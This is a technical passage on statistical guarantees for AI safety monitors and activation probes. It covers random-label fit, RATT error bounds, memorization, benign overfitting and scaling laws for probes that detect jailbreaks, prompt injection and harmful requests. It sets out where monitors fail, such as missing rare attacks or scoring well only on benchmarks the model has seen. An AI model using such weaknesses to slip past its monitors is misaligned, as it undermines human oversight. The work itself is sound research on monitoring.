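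| Label | Pieces split at random | Whole mice held out |
|---|---|---|
| Stressful situation | 0.932 | 0.886 |
| Genotype | 0.980 | 0.639 |
| One coin flip per mouse | 0.979 | 0.579 |

With the random split, the genotype score is almost identical to the coin-flip score, and the genotype score falls sharply when the network has to classify new mice. The stress score falls much less. Every mouse supplied both stressful and calm pieces, so recognising the mouse didn't reveal the label. Templates that come in harmful and harmless versions protect a monitor in the same way.

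A single set of coin flips can give an unusually high or low score by chance, especially with few groups. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) shuffled diagnoses among people 1,000 times in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*. They trained classifiers to detect Parkinson's disease from smartphone data, with recordings from each person in both the training and the test set. For voice recordings from 22 people, the shuffled AUROCs centred on 0.95, and the score with real diagnoses was near the middle of their distribution. The classifier had apparently learned little beyond how to identify people. For a finger-tapping test, also with 22 people, the real score was in the upper tail of the shuffled scores, so that classifier had also learned something about the disease. The shuffled scores fell as the number of people grew.

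Cover's theorem gives a rough estimate of how many templates a linear probe could fit with random labels. If all conversations from a template had nearly the same activations, each template would act as a single point, and a probe with 3,584 weights could fit coin-flip labels for about 7,000 templates. Real conversations vary more than that, which lowers the number, but the probe could probably still easily fit a dataset with a few hundred templates.

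Holding out later data doesn't solve the problem if the same users come back. In a second dataset, Carlson and colleagues gave each of 16 people one of five random labels. A network tested on a new session from the same people got 93.7% of the labels right, while one tested on new people got 20.9%, about chance. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) could still recognise people from their brain recordings after months. A monitor tested on next month's traffic from the same users could also score higher by recognising them.

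The control task detects recognition only of the groups that a team defines. If the team treats two paraphrased templates as separate groups, they get independent random labels. A monitor that treats them as the same then gains nothing on the control task, but doing so would raise its real score if both templates' real labels are "harmful". When in doubt, a team should therefore group related templates and give them a single random label.

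## Error guarantees computed from random labels

The Rademacher bound has to cover every set of weights a probe could have, including ones that training would never produce. A team can avoid this by adding randomly labelled examples to the training set and checking how many of them the finished monitor has fitted. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *RATT*, turned that count into an error guarantee. The name stands for Randomly Assign, Train and Track, and the method works as follows:

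1. Take n examples with real labels, and a smaller number m of unlabelled examples from the same source.
2. Give each unlabelled example a coin-flip label and train on all n + m examples in the usual way.
3. Compute the monitor's error on the real labels, E_real, and its error on the coin flips, E_random.

Their Theorem 1 holds for two classes and for training that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on the combined data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

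error on new data ≤ E_real + (1 − 2E_random) + (√2 × E_random + 2 + m/(2n)) × √(ln(4/δ)/m)

The middle term is 0 if the monitor gets half of the coin flips wrong, as it would by guessing, and 1 if it fits them all. The last term allows for sampling error. It shrinks as m grows and doesn't depend on how many weights the monitor has.

### Why the bound holds

About half of the labels assigned by coin flip are correct. Nobody knows which ones, but the proof requires only the error rates on the correctly labeled and mislabeled examples.

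1. Training tries to fit the wrong labels along with everything else, so apart from sampling error, the monitor matches them at least as often as it would match new wrong labels. With two classes, disagreeing with a wrong label means giving the right answer. The monitor's accuracy on new data is therefore at least its error on the wrong labels, E_wrong.
2. E_random is roughly the average of E_wrong and the error on the lucky half, so E_wrong is roughly 2E_random minus the error on the lucky half.
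3. The lucky examples have true labels and come from the same source as the n real ones, so the error on them is roughly E_real.

Together these steps give an accuracy of at least 2E_random − E_real, which is the theorem without its sampling term. If a monitor gets 2% of the real labels and 47% of the random labels wrong, it must disagree with about 92% of the random labels that are incorrect. Its error on new data is then at most about 8%, before allowing for sampling.

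To prove step 1, Garg and colleagues compare the trained classifier with an ideal one, which would be best if the training set contained all possible wrongly labelled examples instead of a finite sample of them. The ideal classifier doesn't depend on which wrongly labelled examples the team drew, so a standard inequality limits how much its error on those examples can differ from its error on new ones. The trained classifier's error on the actual training set is no higher than the ideal one's, and the ideal classifier's error on the idealised set is no higher than the trained one's. Step 1 follows from these two comparisons and the inequality.

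The middle term equals 2a − 1, where a is the monitor's accuracy on the random labels. Rademacher complexity has the same form, but there a is the best accuracy that any classifier in the class could reach. If the complexity is measured on m examples, RATT's main terms are never looser than those of a Rademacher bound, but its sampling term is larger. With 5,000 real and 1,000 random labels, the sampling term is about seven times as large. The complete RATT bound can therefore be looser for a very simple class of classifiers, although Garg and colleagues conclude that it never is. RATT is much better for large models that could fit any labels but didn't fit the random ones in a particular training run.

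### Which training methods the guarantee covers

Developers rarely train a monitor by minimising the number of errors. For linear classifiers, Garg and colleagues also prove a version for gradient descent on the squared loss, with or without a ridge penalty. Its key step follows from an exact formula for least squares:

output for example i = h × its own label + (1 − h) × the output of a probe trained without it

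Here h is the weight of the example's own label, as in the earlier least-squares calculation. Including an example can only pull the output towards that example's label. So the error on the wrong labels in the training set is no higher than it would be if the team left out each example in turn and retrained.

This version also requires stability, meaning that removing one training example changes the answer on a new input with probability at most β/n, where n is the number of training examples and β is a constant. Its sampling terms are larger than those of Theorem 1. The team proved only that a probe trained with early stopping gives outputs close to those of a ridge probe, which doesn't guarantee the same classifications. The proof doesn't cover logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe.

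For deep networks, Garg and colleagues assume step 1 instead of proving it. They consider the assumption uncontroversial late in training, when networks fit even the wrong labels. For early training, they rely on evidence that deep networks at first learn much as linear models do. The method works best early in training because networks usually fit patterns before noise.

The bound held in all of their experiments. They fine-tuned BERT for one pass on 20,000 film reviews with real sentiment labels and 4,000 with random ones. With 90% confidence, the bound put accuracy on new reviews at 79.8% or more, and the actual accuracy was 88.0%. The sampling term is about 8 points at this sample size, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

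A wide two-layer network trained without regularisation on handwritten digits fitted all its random labels, and its guaranteed accuracy was zero. Weight decay or early stopping restored a tight bound. With ten classes, the sampling term is much larger. The table gives accuracies in percent for networks trained on 40,000 images with real labels and 8,000 with random ones. The guarantee subtracts a sampling term of 30.7 points.

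| Dataset and network | Predicted, before sampling term | Guaranteed | Actual | Best with real labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, perceptron | 93.1 | 62.4 | 97.4 | 97.9 |
| Handwritten digits, ResNet | 96.8 | 66.1 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10, perceptron | 48.4 | 17.7 | 54.2 | 60.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 76.4 | 45.7 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

The guarantee applies only to the model trained with the random labels, which can be worse than the one a team would otherwise use. BERT could reach 92.5% accuracy on the film reviews without the random labels, about four points higher than with them.

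### What RATT would give a safety team

Suppose a team trains a monitor on 5,000 labelled and 1,000 randomly labelled conversations, and it gets 2% of the real labels and 47% of the random ones wrong. At 95% confidence, Theorem 1 limits its error on new data to

0.02 + 0.06 + 2.76 × 0.066 ≈ 0.26

With ten times as much data of both kinds and the same error rates, the limit is about 14%. If the monitor is a least-squares probe, the version for gradient descent applies. The limits then rise to about 54% and 23%, even with β set to 1. The true β is hard to measure and may well be larger for a probe with thousands of weights.

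Held-out labels give a much tighter error guarantee for the same effort. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error on new data to the observed error plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), where N is the number of held-out examples. If the monitor gets 2% of 1,000 held-out examples wrong, the limit is about 6%. An exact binomial calculation lowers it to about 3%. By Hoeffding's inequality, 25 held-out examples with no errors would match RATT's 26%, and about 80 would match its 14%.

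A team that can label a few dozen more conversations therefore has little reason to use RATT for the guarantee alone. Garg and colleagues suggest it for cases where a team has no labelled held-out data, not as a general replacement for such data. They also point out that a held-out set becomes less trustworthy each time a team uses it to make a choice.

Unlabelled traffic is plentiful, so m could be larger. Raising it from 1,000 to 4,000 would lower the limit from 26% to 18% if both error rates stayed the same. But 44% of the training examples would then have random labels, which would probably make the monitor worse.

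The limit also depends on the monitor not fitting the random labels. By Cover's theorem, a probe with 3,584 weights almost certainly could fit all 6,000 labels, real and random. If training minimised errors, the probe would then make no errors on these labels, and the limit would be 114%, which guarantees nothing.

Least squares doesn't do much better. With 3,584 weights and 6,000 examples, h is about 0.6. By the formula above, the probe's answer on each example matches that example's random label unless the prediction from the other examples has the opposite sign and a size greater than h/(1 − h), or about 1.5. Few predictions are that large, since the labels are +1 and −1. The probe would get at most about 11% of the random labels wrong, and the formula in Theorem 1 would give a limit of about 93% or more.

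With 60,000 examples, the threshold falls to about 0.06. Most predictions are then strong enough to override a coin flip, and an error of 47% on the random labels becomes plausible. A team with only 6,000 examples would have to use a stronger penalty to reduce the probe's effective dimension, perhaps to a few hundred.

The theorem still holds with a penalty if the team sets the penalty's strength without looking at the training data. If the team tries 20 strengths and keeps the one with the lowest limit, it has to divide δ by 20, which raises the limit in the example from 26% to 32%.

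The unlabelled examples must also come from the same source as the labelled ones. Safety teams often have labelled synthetic conversations and unlabelled real ones, and combining them would be a mistake. Suppose a monitor gets 2% of the synthetic labels wrong but only guesses on real traffic. It also gets half of the random labels on that traffic wrong, so the formula gives 2% plus the sampling term, although the monitor's error on real traffic is 50%.

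### Splitting a probe's generalization gap into three parts

Developers train a probe on the activations of a language model that learned without the probe's labels. In *For self-supervised learning, Rationality implies generalization, provably*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) studied the same kind of classifier for images. They trained a large network on unlabelled images, or downloaded one already trained that way, then froze it and trained a simple classifier, usually linear, on its outputs.

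To measure memorization, they corrupted a small share η of the training labels, usually 5%, and trained the simple classifier again. They then scored the new classifier against the original, uncorrupted labels. The generalization gap is at most the sum of three gaps, counting a negative one as zero:

- The robustness gap is the training accuracy without corruption minus the training accuracy with it.
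- The memorization gap is the accuracy on all training examples in the corrupted run minus the accuracy on the corrupted examples alone.
- The rationality gap is the accuracy on those corrupted examples minus the accuracy on test data in the original run.

Suppose a probe has a training accuracy of 99% and a test accuracy of 93%. When it is retrained with some of the training labels corrupted, it gives the original label for 98% of all training examples and 94% of the corrupted ones. The robustness, memorization and rationality gaps are then one, four and one percentage points, which add up to the generalization gap of six.

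A positive rationality gap is strange because it means that a probe trained with the wrong label for a harmful request is more likely to classify the request as harmful than a probe that never trained on it. The gap was close to zero in most of the team's measurements on CIFAR-10.

Their main theorem limits the memorization gap:

memorization gap ≤ (1/η) × √(C/(2n))

C measures how much information about the corruption ends up in the simple classifier's answers, and it can't exceed the number of bits needed to describe that classifier. The size of the frozen network doesn't appear in the limit, so a probe on a small language model would have the same limit as a probe on a very large one if C were the same. The theorem doesn't cover fine-tuned monitors, because fine-tuning lets the labels change the activations.

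Description length alone is too crude for a probe. A probe with 3,584 weights of 16 bits each takes 57,344 bits to describe. With that number as C and 5% corruption, the formula gives a limit below 100% only when there are more than about 11.5 million training examples. Bansal and colleagues instead estimated C from repeated runs with different corrupted labels. The table gives some of their results in percentage points. In the ImageNet row with altered copies, the training data also includes ten cropped or recoloured versions of each image.

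| Frozen network and data | Actual gap | Robustness | Memorization | Rationality | Limit on the gap from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 1.97 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 15.75 |
| AMDIM, CIFAR-10 | 6.68 | 2.08 | 5.69 | 0.00 | 70.52 |
| AMDIM with ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 14.73 | 1.81 | 16.63 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| SimCLRv2, ImageNet | 11.02 | 0.74 | 7.51 | 2.78 | not computed |
| SimCLRv2, ImageNet with altered copies | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 47.90 |

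Memorization accounts for most of the larger gaps. The theorem's bounds are loose, but a team doesn't need them because it can measure the memorization gap directly with one extra training run.

Bansal and colleagues also trained the simple classifiers on completely random CIFAR-10 labels. Training accuracy was 22% on SimCLR's outputs and 18% on AMDIM's, where guessing gives 10% and training the whole network gives 100%. A low random-label fit does not guarantee good performance on new inputs, and they give an example. Suppose a frozen network produces excellent features for every input in the training set and all zeros for anything else. A small linear classifier on those features could fit few random labels and would have a small memorization gap, yet it would be useless on new inputs. The failure would appear only in the rationality gap, which takes labelled test data to measure. A team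 with that data can compute the generalization gap directly, so the three-way split is more useful for explaining a gap than for guaranteeing that it is small.

A milder version of this could affect monitors. If a language model trained on the text of a public safety benchmark, its activations may separate that benchmark's conversations better than new ones. Neither held-out examples from the same benchmark nor RATT would reveal this, because the model would have seen all of the benchmark's conversations.

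### Recent guarantees for language-model classifiers

Recent work on guarantees for text classifiers mostly uses methods other than random labels. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) trains a simpler second classifier that has a tight error guarantee, then counts how often it disagrees with the original on unlabelled data. When the original is wrong, either the simpler classifier is wrong too or the two disagree. If the simpler classifier's error is at most 5% and the two disagree on 3% of inputs, the original's error is at most 8%, plus an allowance for sampling. The researchers tested this on DistilBERT and GPT-2 classifiers of Amazon reviews. Like RATT, the method needs unlabelled data from the same source, but it leaves the original classifier unchanged, so it is the better choice for a monitor already in use.

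Some guarantees cover only a modified version of the model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that an earlier bound for Llama 2 applied only to a version with its weights compressed to 2 bits each.

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) computes how far the trained weights could move if any one training example were replaced. It applies this method to classifiers trained on top of large language models, without assuming that the loss has a convenient shape. The main guarantee covers the average generalization gap over all training sets a team might have drawn, so the gap for the monitor the team actually trained could be larger.

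*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) checks whether a classifier flags every point in a harmful region of its internal representation space, rather than measuring its average error. The tested classifiers, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, all left parts of these regions unflagged. A classifier can still have a low average error if ordinary inputs rarely land in those parts.

### When danger is rare

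An even more basic problem is that a monitor can have a very low average error without detecting anything. If 1% of conversations are dangerous, a monitor that never fires is wrong only 1% of the time. It also fits the random labels no better than chance, since it calls every conversation harmless and half of the random labels are "harmless". With 50,000 real and 10,000 random labels, Theorem 1 limits its error to about 7%. The limit for the working monitor in the earlier example was 14%, so a team that chose by the guarantee would pick the monitor that never fires.

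To guarantee that a monitor misses at most 10% of dangerous conversations when they make up 1% of traffic, a team would need an overall error limit of 0.1%. Even if the monitor made no errors on the real labels and did not fit the random ones at all, RATT would need about 35 million randomly labelled examples to guarantee that limit.

Resistance to random labels can also make rare dangers harder to learn. *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (Chiu, Wang and Kominers, 2020) studies a training method that gradually replaces suspicious labels with the model's own predictions and gives less weight to examples the model classifies with low confidence. Models trained this way fit neither random labels nor rare classes in unbalanced data. The paper calls the failure on rare classes a necessary consequence of robustness to label noise. This claim seems too strong for a rare class whose members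 clearly resemble one another, but a handful of unusual attacks could look just like labelling mistakes.

A team can't fix this by applying RATT to dangerous conversations alone, because it would first have to know which unlabelled conversations are dangerous. It can instead apply Hoeffding's inequality to labelled dangerous examples. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), which describes a guard model that passes its verdict and an explanation to the main model, uses the inequality this way to put an upper bound on how often the main model disregards a "harmful" verdict. If a monitor misses 15 of 300 held-out dangerous conversations, the inequality gives 95% confidence that its miss rate on new ones from the same source is at most about 12%. The team would need a separate bound for false alarms.

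These limits depend on correct labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that a guard classifier with 0.8 billion parameters missed 9.5% of the harmful examples in an English benchmark. Correcting annotation errors lowered the miss rate to 3.1%, but lowered the false-alarm rate only from 4.3% to 3.2%. A limit on the miss rate computed from the original labels would have been more than six points too high.

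## Whether random-label capacity predicts performance on new data

Both the theory and the experiments suggest that a monitor's ability to fit random labels is, on its own, a poor predictor of how well it does on new data, though it matters when labels are scarce or noisy. The guarantees in the last section get weaker as a monitor fits more random labels, but they only limit how badly it can do. A monitor that can fit any set of random labels may still do well on new inputs, and one that can fit very few may do badly.

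### When fitting noise does little harm

A probe that fits all its training labels also fits any that are wrong. How much this harms its predictions depends on how the number of weights compares with the number of examples. As the number of weights grows, error on new data often falls, rises to a peak near the point where the probe can only just fit its training labels, and then falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent and usually discuss it in connection with neural networks, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to work from about three decades earlier and reproduces it with a linear model.

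Least squares shows the peak clearly. Suppose a probe has N weights and P training examples, the activations are Gaussian and equally strong in every direction, and the labels contain random noise. If many sets of weights fit the labels exactly, the probe uses the smallest. A standard calculation gives the squared error that the noise adds on new inputs, as a multiple of the noise variance:

added error = N/(P − N − 1) if P > N + 1, and P/(N − P − 1) if N > P + 1

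The table applies this to the 3,584-weight probe from the earlier sections and repeats its approximate random-label fit.

| Training examples | Coin flips that least squares fits | Added error from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.39 |
| 3,500 | 100% | 42 |
| 7,168 | 84% | 1.0 |
| 20,000 | 68% | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 58% | 0.04 |

The probe fits random labels perfectly with either 200 or 3,500 examples, but label noise does about 700 times as much damage with 3,500. With that many examples, the choice of weights is tightly constrained, so fitting the wrong labels requires very large weights. With 200 examples, small changes spread over thousands of weights are enough to fit them.

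More data can therefore make a probe worse. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) describes a classifier that made more errors when trained on three times as many examples. The risk is greatest for probes trained to convergence with no penalty. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent is no longer expected with early stopping and similar precautions, and that it generally doesn't appear when researchers scale up language models.

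Despite the low figure for 200 examples, such a probe may still be poor. If all directions are equally strong, the probe spreads the real pattern as thinly as the noise and recovers only about 6% of the pattern. A probe can fit noise and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting, only if the activations have a few strong directions that carry the real pattern and a great many weak ones that can absorb the noise.

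Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out how many weak directions it takes. Sort the variances of the activations from largest to smallest, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and define two measures of how many directions remain after the first k:

r(k) = Σ λᵢ / λₖ₊₁ and R(k) = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², each summed over i > k

R(k) is the participation ratio of the remaining directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which r(k) is at least a constant times P. Up to constant factors, the added error from noise is then

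k*/P + P/R(k*)

The first part arises because the probe has to estimate its weights along the k* strong directions from P noisy labels. The second part is small only if the weak directions greatly outnumber the examples. The theorem also requires the total variance divided by the largest single variance to be small compared with P. Otherwise the probe may fail to learn the real pattern even without noise.

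Suppose 10 of the 3,584 directions have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0.001. Ignoring the constants, the added error is about 0.1 with 200 examples and 0.6 with 2,000. The probe can fit any set of random labels in both cases, so a team couldn't distinguish them by its random-label fit.

These results are about squared error, but a monitor has to classify. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) studies the classifier that logistic regression without a penalty approaches when the training labels are separable. In its model, each input is its class centre plus noise, and some training labels are flipped. For the simplest case, the paper proves that when N is much larger than P², overfitting is benign if the distance from each class centre to the origin is much larger than (N/P)^(1/4), and harmful if it is not.

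*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) explains how this can work. The learned weights are the sum of a part that points from one class to the other and a part built from the noise in the training examples. The noise part lets the classifier fit mislabelled training examples, but it hardly affects the answer on a new input, because with so many dimensions the noise in any two examples is almost perpendicular.

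For the 3,584-weight probe, N equals P² at about 60 examples, so the proof covers only training sets much smaller than that and doesn't establish whether overfitting is benign with 500 examples. Hashimoto and colleagues also found that flipped labels contribute error that doesn't shrink as the classes move further apart. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) reports that a bias term (a constant added to the probe's score) can make the requirements even stricter, because it gives all the examples something in common.

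Overfitting on real activations is probably between benign and harmful. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) trained probes on Pythia, a family of open language models, using only the m strongest directions of the activations. The variances along the directions fell off roughly as a power law. If a power law continued indefinitely, Bartlett and colleagues' conditions would hold only for a very narrow range of decay rates. With large training sets, the probes did better with more directions. When the researchers corrupted some training labels, the best m fell across several datasets and both model sizes tested. This supports limiting a probe's capacity when its labels are unreliable.

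### Rare cases that a monitor may have to memorize

Limiting memorization can also do harm. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model may have to memorize even labels that look useless. He treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, a few common and most rare, so a training set contains many examples that are the only one from their subpopulation. Some of these come from subpopulations so rare that the model will probably never see another member, while others come from subpopulations that make up about 1/P of all inputs, which the model is likely to see again.

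A single example doesn't show whether it is mislabelled or is rare but correctly labelled. If the model can't work out the label from other examples, it can get the rare ones right only by memorizing both kinds. This is worth doing when the observed label is probably correct, even with some label noise. But when a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, the model can learn the right label from them, and memorizing the wrong one can only hurt.

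Feldman calculates the loss in accuracy for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. Each of these that the model gets wrong raises its expected error on new data by at least 0.47/50,000. With ten classes, a model that can only guess on these examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. By the same calculation, a monitor with two classes would lose about 4.

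Those 4 points could fall mainly on dangerous requests. If most harmless traffic belongs to common types and most attacks are unusual, the examples that occur only once will include a large share of the attacks. A team that used a heavy penalty to reduce random-label fit might miss the cases it built the monitor to catch.

The argument depends on the assumption that the rare example's label can't be inferred from the rest of the data. A language model's activations may already place a new kind of attack near familiar ones, in which case a probe can catch it without memorizing anything. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

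Feldman's early evidence came from differentially private training, which limits how much a model can depend on any one example. On photographs of house numbers, private training reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for ordinary training. But private training also adds noise to learning, so reduced memorization may not explain the whole difference.

### Suppressing memorization in image classifiers

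A more direct test is to reduce memorization during ordinary training and see what happens to accuracy. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They used a random label prediction head, an extra layer that learns random labels from a classifier's internal features. Their earlier paper, *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, used a similar layer. Training on the random labels changed only the head, so the head measured memorization without affecting it.

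Becker and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet and had the head predict random labels drawn from 100,000 possibilities. By the end of training, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, compared with one in 100,000 by guessing. This differs from the random-label fit defined earlier because they didn't train the network itself on random labels. But when they varied the width of another network, the head's accuracy closely tracked how well the whole network could fit random labels.

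They then added a penalty that changed the network's features whenever the head predicted a random label correctly. On ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%, although training accuracy fell. As a check, they drew new random labels on every pass through the data, so there was nothing to memorize, and the same penalty gave no improvement.

On CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 training images in 100 classes, the penalty by contrast lowered test accuracy, although it brought the head's accuracy down to chance and left training accuracy unchanged. Their earlier paper had also found no gain on this dataset. The type of network doesn't explain the difference, because a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 also got worse.

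Becker and colleagues suggest that the size of the dataset matters. With plenty of examples, suppressing memorization pushes the network towards features that a whole class shares. With few, the shared features may be accidents of the sample, and a new image is more likely to resemble one that the network has memorized. Several of their experiments support this:

- On smaller portions of ImageNet, the network memorized more, but suppressing memorization no longer helped.
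- On a version of ImageNet with some classes deliberately made rare, the penalized network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images.
- With random errors added to the ImageNet labels, the penalty improved test accuracy substantially.

Feldman's argument predicts the second result, which is the most worrying one for a monitor that has only a few examples of each kind of attack. The only text classifier tested, RoBERTa on questions from Yahoo! Answers, didn't improve with the penalty.

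The measurement also depends on which layer the head is attached to. When the researchers penalized only the last of the vision transformer's 12 layers, heads on layers 2 to 6 became better at predicting random labels. Penalizing all 12 layers removed most of the memorization, but it also eliminated the gain in test accuracy. A safety team that measured memorization only at a monitor's final layer could therefore miss memorization that had moved to earlier layers.

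The head also doesn't identify which real labels the network has memorized. Becker and colleagues compared its accuracy on each CIFAR-100 image with published estimates of Feldman's measure, which compares a model trained with the image to one trained without it, and found a correlation of only 0.08. Noisy measurement can't be the main reason, since repeated estimates of the head's accuracy on each image had a correlation of about 0.9.

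### Safety probes with a million labels, and with ten

The largest study of safety probes suggests that a team can predict a probe's performance quite well without measuring its capacity. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built six datasets covering false statements, agreement with false claims, violations of content policies, harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in data that a model reads). Each dataset contains pairs of examples that differ only in the words that determine the label. They trained probes on 20 language models from five families, using 32 to a million labels, and scored them on 36,000 separate examples per dataset.

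They define a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. With enough labels, it levels off at a floor that depends on M, the size of the language model in billions of parameters:

E(M) = A × M^(−α)

With L labels, the error is

E(M, L) = E(M) + (0.5 − E(M)) × B / (B + L√M)

Under the first formula, larger models are easier to probe. Under the second, error starts at 0.5, the same as guessing, and falls towards the floor as labels are added, with larger models needing fewer labels. For probes that detect false statements in the Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is 3,400. A probe on the 7B model, which has 7.62 billion parameters, would have an error of about 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with a million. After fitting the constants on a family's smaller models, Wu and Wei predicted the error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

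They compared two kinds of linear probe. One reads the last token at a single layer and has 3,584 weights on the 7-billion-parameter model. The other reads every token at every layer and has 100,352. The formula above is for the larger probe. The formula for the smaller one needs an extra constant, which makes the error fall more gradually. The table shows how many labels each probe needed for its error to fall halfway from chance to its floor.

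| Qwen2.5 model | Single-layer probe: weights | Labels to halfway | All-layer probe: weights | Labels to halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 896 | 1,788 | 21,504 | 8,177 |
| 3 billion | 2,048 | 127 | 73,728 | 975 |
| 7 billion | 3,584 | 99 | 100,352 | 2,132 |
| 72 billion | 8,192 | 15 | 655,360 | 243 |

On each language model, the probe with more weights needed more labels, as expected from its greater capacity. However, probes on larger language models mostly needed fewer labels despite having more weights, so the information in the activations evidently mattered more than the size of the probe. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the smaller probe got halfway with 99 labels, although by Cover's theorem it could fit random labels on about 7,000 examples.

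On the same model and task, the larger probe did better when labels were plentiful, first overtaking the smaller one at about 32,000 labels. By the least-squares formula, the smaller probe would fit roughly 64% of that many random labels. The larger probe had three weights per label and could probably have fitted nearly all of them without a penalty and with enough training. A team that chose the probe with the lower random-label fit would have ended up with the worse monitor.

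With 32 labels, the smaller probe's AUROC was up to 0.28 higher. Random-label fit couldn't have predicted this gap either, because both kinds of probe had far more weights than labels and could have fitted any labelling.

This comparison doesn't isolate capacity, because the all-layer probe also has access to more information and Wu and Wei chose the penalties separately for each training run. They did not measure random-label fit, so the number of weights has to stand in for it. In another comparison, they kept the input the same and replaced the single-layer probe with a small neural network with 256 hidden units, which had about 256 times as many weights. With a million labels, this changed the AUROC by an average of only 0.001 across 13 language models.

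At the other extreme, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples. Some probes detected spam from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, which also have 3,584 numbers, and others detected dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had many more negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). Even the largest sets were far below the separability threshold, so an unpenalised linear probe could have fitted any labels on them.

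For the five best kinds of probe, the extra negatives still raised the AUROC on new examples by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. The share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by 9 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positives, the improvement in AUROC almost disappeared. Tyagi and Heimersheim conclude that a few positives can be enough to train a useful probe if negatives are plentiful.

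That conclusion may be too optimistic for real misbehaviour. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the researchers kept only emails that the model classified correctly. They also chose the five kinds of probe with the highest scores, which favours probes that scored well by chance. On text messages, the extra negatives raised the AUROC slightly but lowered the share of spam caught.

No published study seems to have measured the random-label fit of several safety monitors and compared it with how often they fail in use. Such a study would have to check whether random-label fit helps predict failures beyond what an ordinary held-out score predicts, because a team would normally have that score already. Until someone does this, the idea that a monitor with low random-label fit is safer to deploy remains a guess.

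### What an unused test set can settle

Tyagi and Heimersheim knew that their probes worked because they had plenty of held-out positives. A safety team with enough of its own can measure a monitor's miss rate directly, and then capacity hardly matters. If a monitor misses a fraction m of dangerous requests, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

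m ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no misses in 500 positives, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 0.6%. This limit is the same for a probe with 3,584 weights and a fine-tuned model with billions, even if the model has memorized every training label. This is a convincing objection to using random-label fit as a general measure of trust. A team that has 500 fresh, independent positives should rely on the results from those.

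The limit applies only to new requests from the same source. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports probes that were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but lost between 15 and 99 percentage points on other datasets. Random-label fit doesn't show how a probe will perform on other datasets either, because it is measured on the original training inputs.

Capacity becomes more useful when positives are too scarce to set aside for testing. Suppose a team has ten positives. If it holds out five and the monitor catches them all, the miss rate could still be as high as 45%, and the team has lost half of its positive training data. It can instead hold out one positive at a time and retrain, but even if the retrained monitors caught all ten, the miss rate could still be as high as about 26%.

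In that situation the training score may still be informative, depending on capacity. If a 3,584-weight probe separates ten positives from ten negatives, the result is uninformative, because the probe could have fit any labelling of those 20 examples. But suppose the team fixes a scoring direction in advance, perhaps from another dataset, and uses the 20 examples only to choose a threshold. A threshold can divide 20 scores in only 21 ways, out of about a million possible labellings, so it would perfectly fit labels chosen by coin flips only about once in 50,000 tries. A perfect training score would then be good evidence that the direction is related to the labels, though the team would still not know the miss rate precisely.

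Capacity can also matter when a team reuses a test set. If the team trains 100 versions of a monitor in advance and picks one that catches all 500 test positives, it can correct for the choice by dividing the 5% by 100. This raises the limit from 0.6% to only 1.5%, whatever the capacity of the versions. The correction fails if the team looks at the missed requests, adds similar ones to the training data and tests again on the same 500. The 500 then gradually become training examples, and a monitor that can memorize them can reach a perfect score without improving on other requests.

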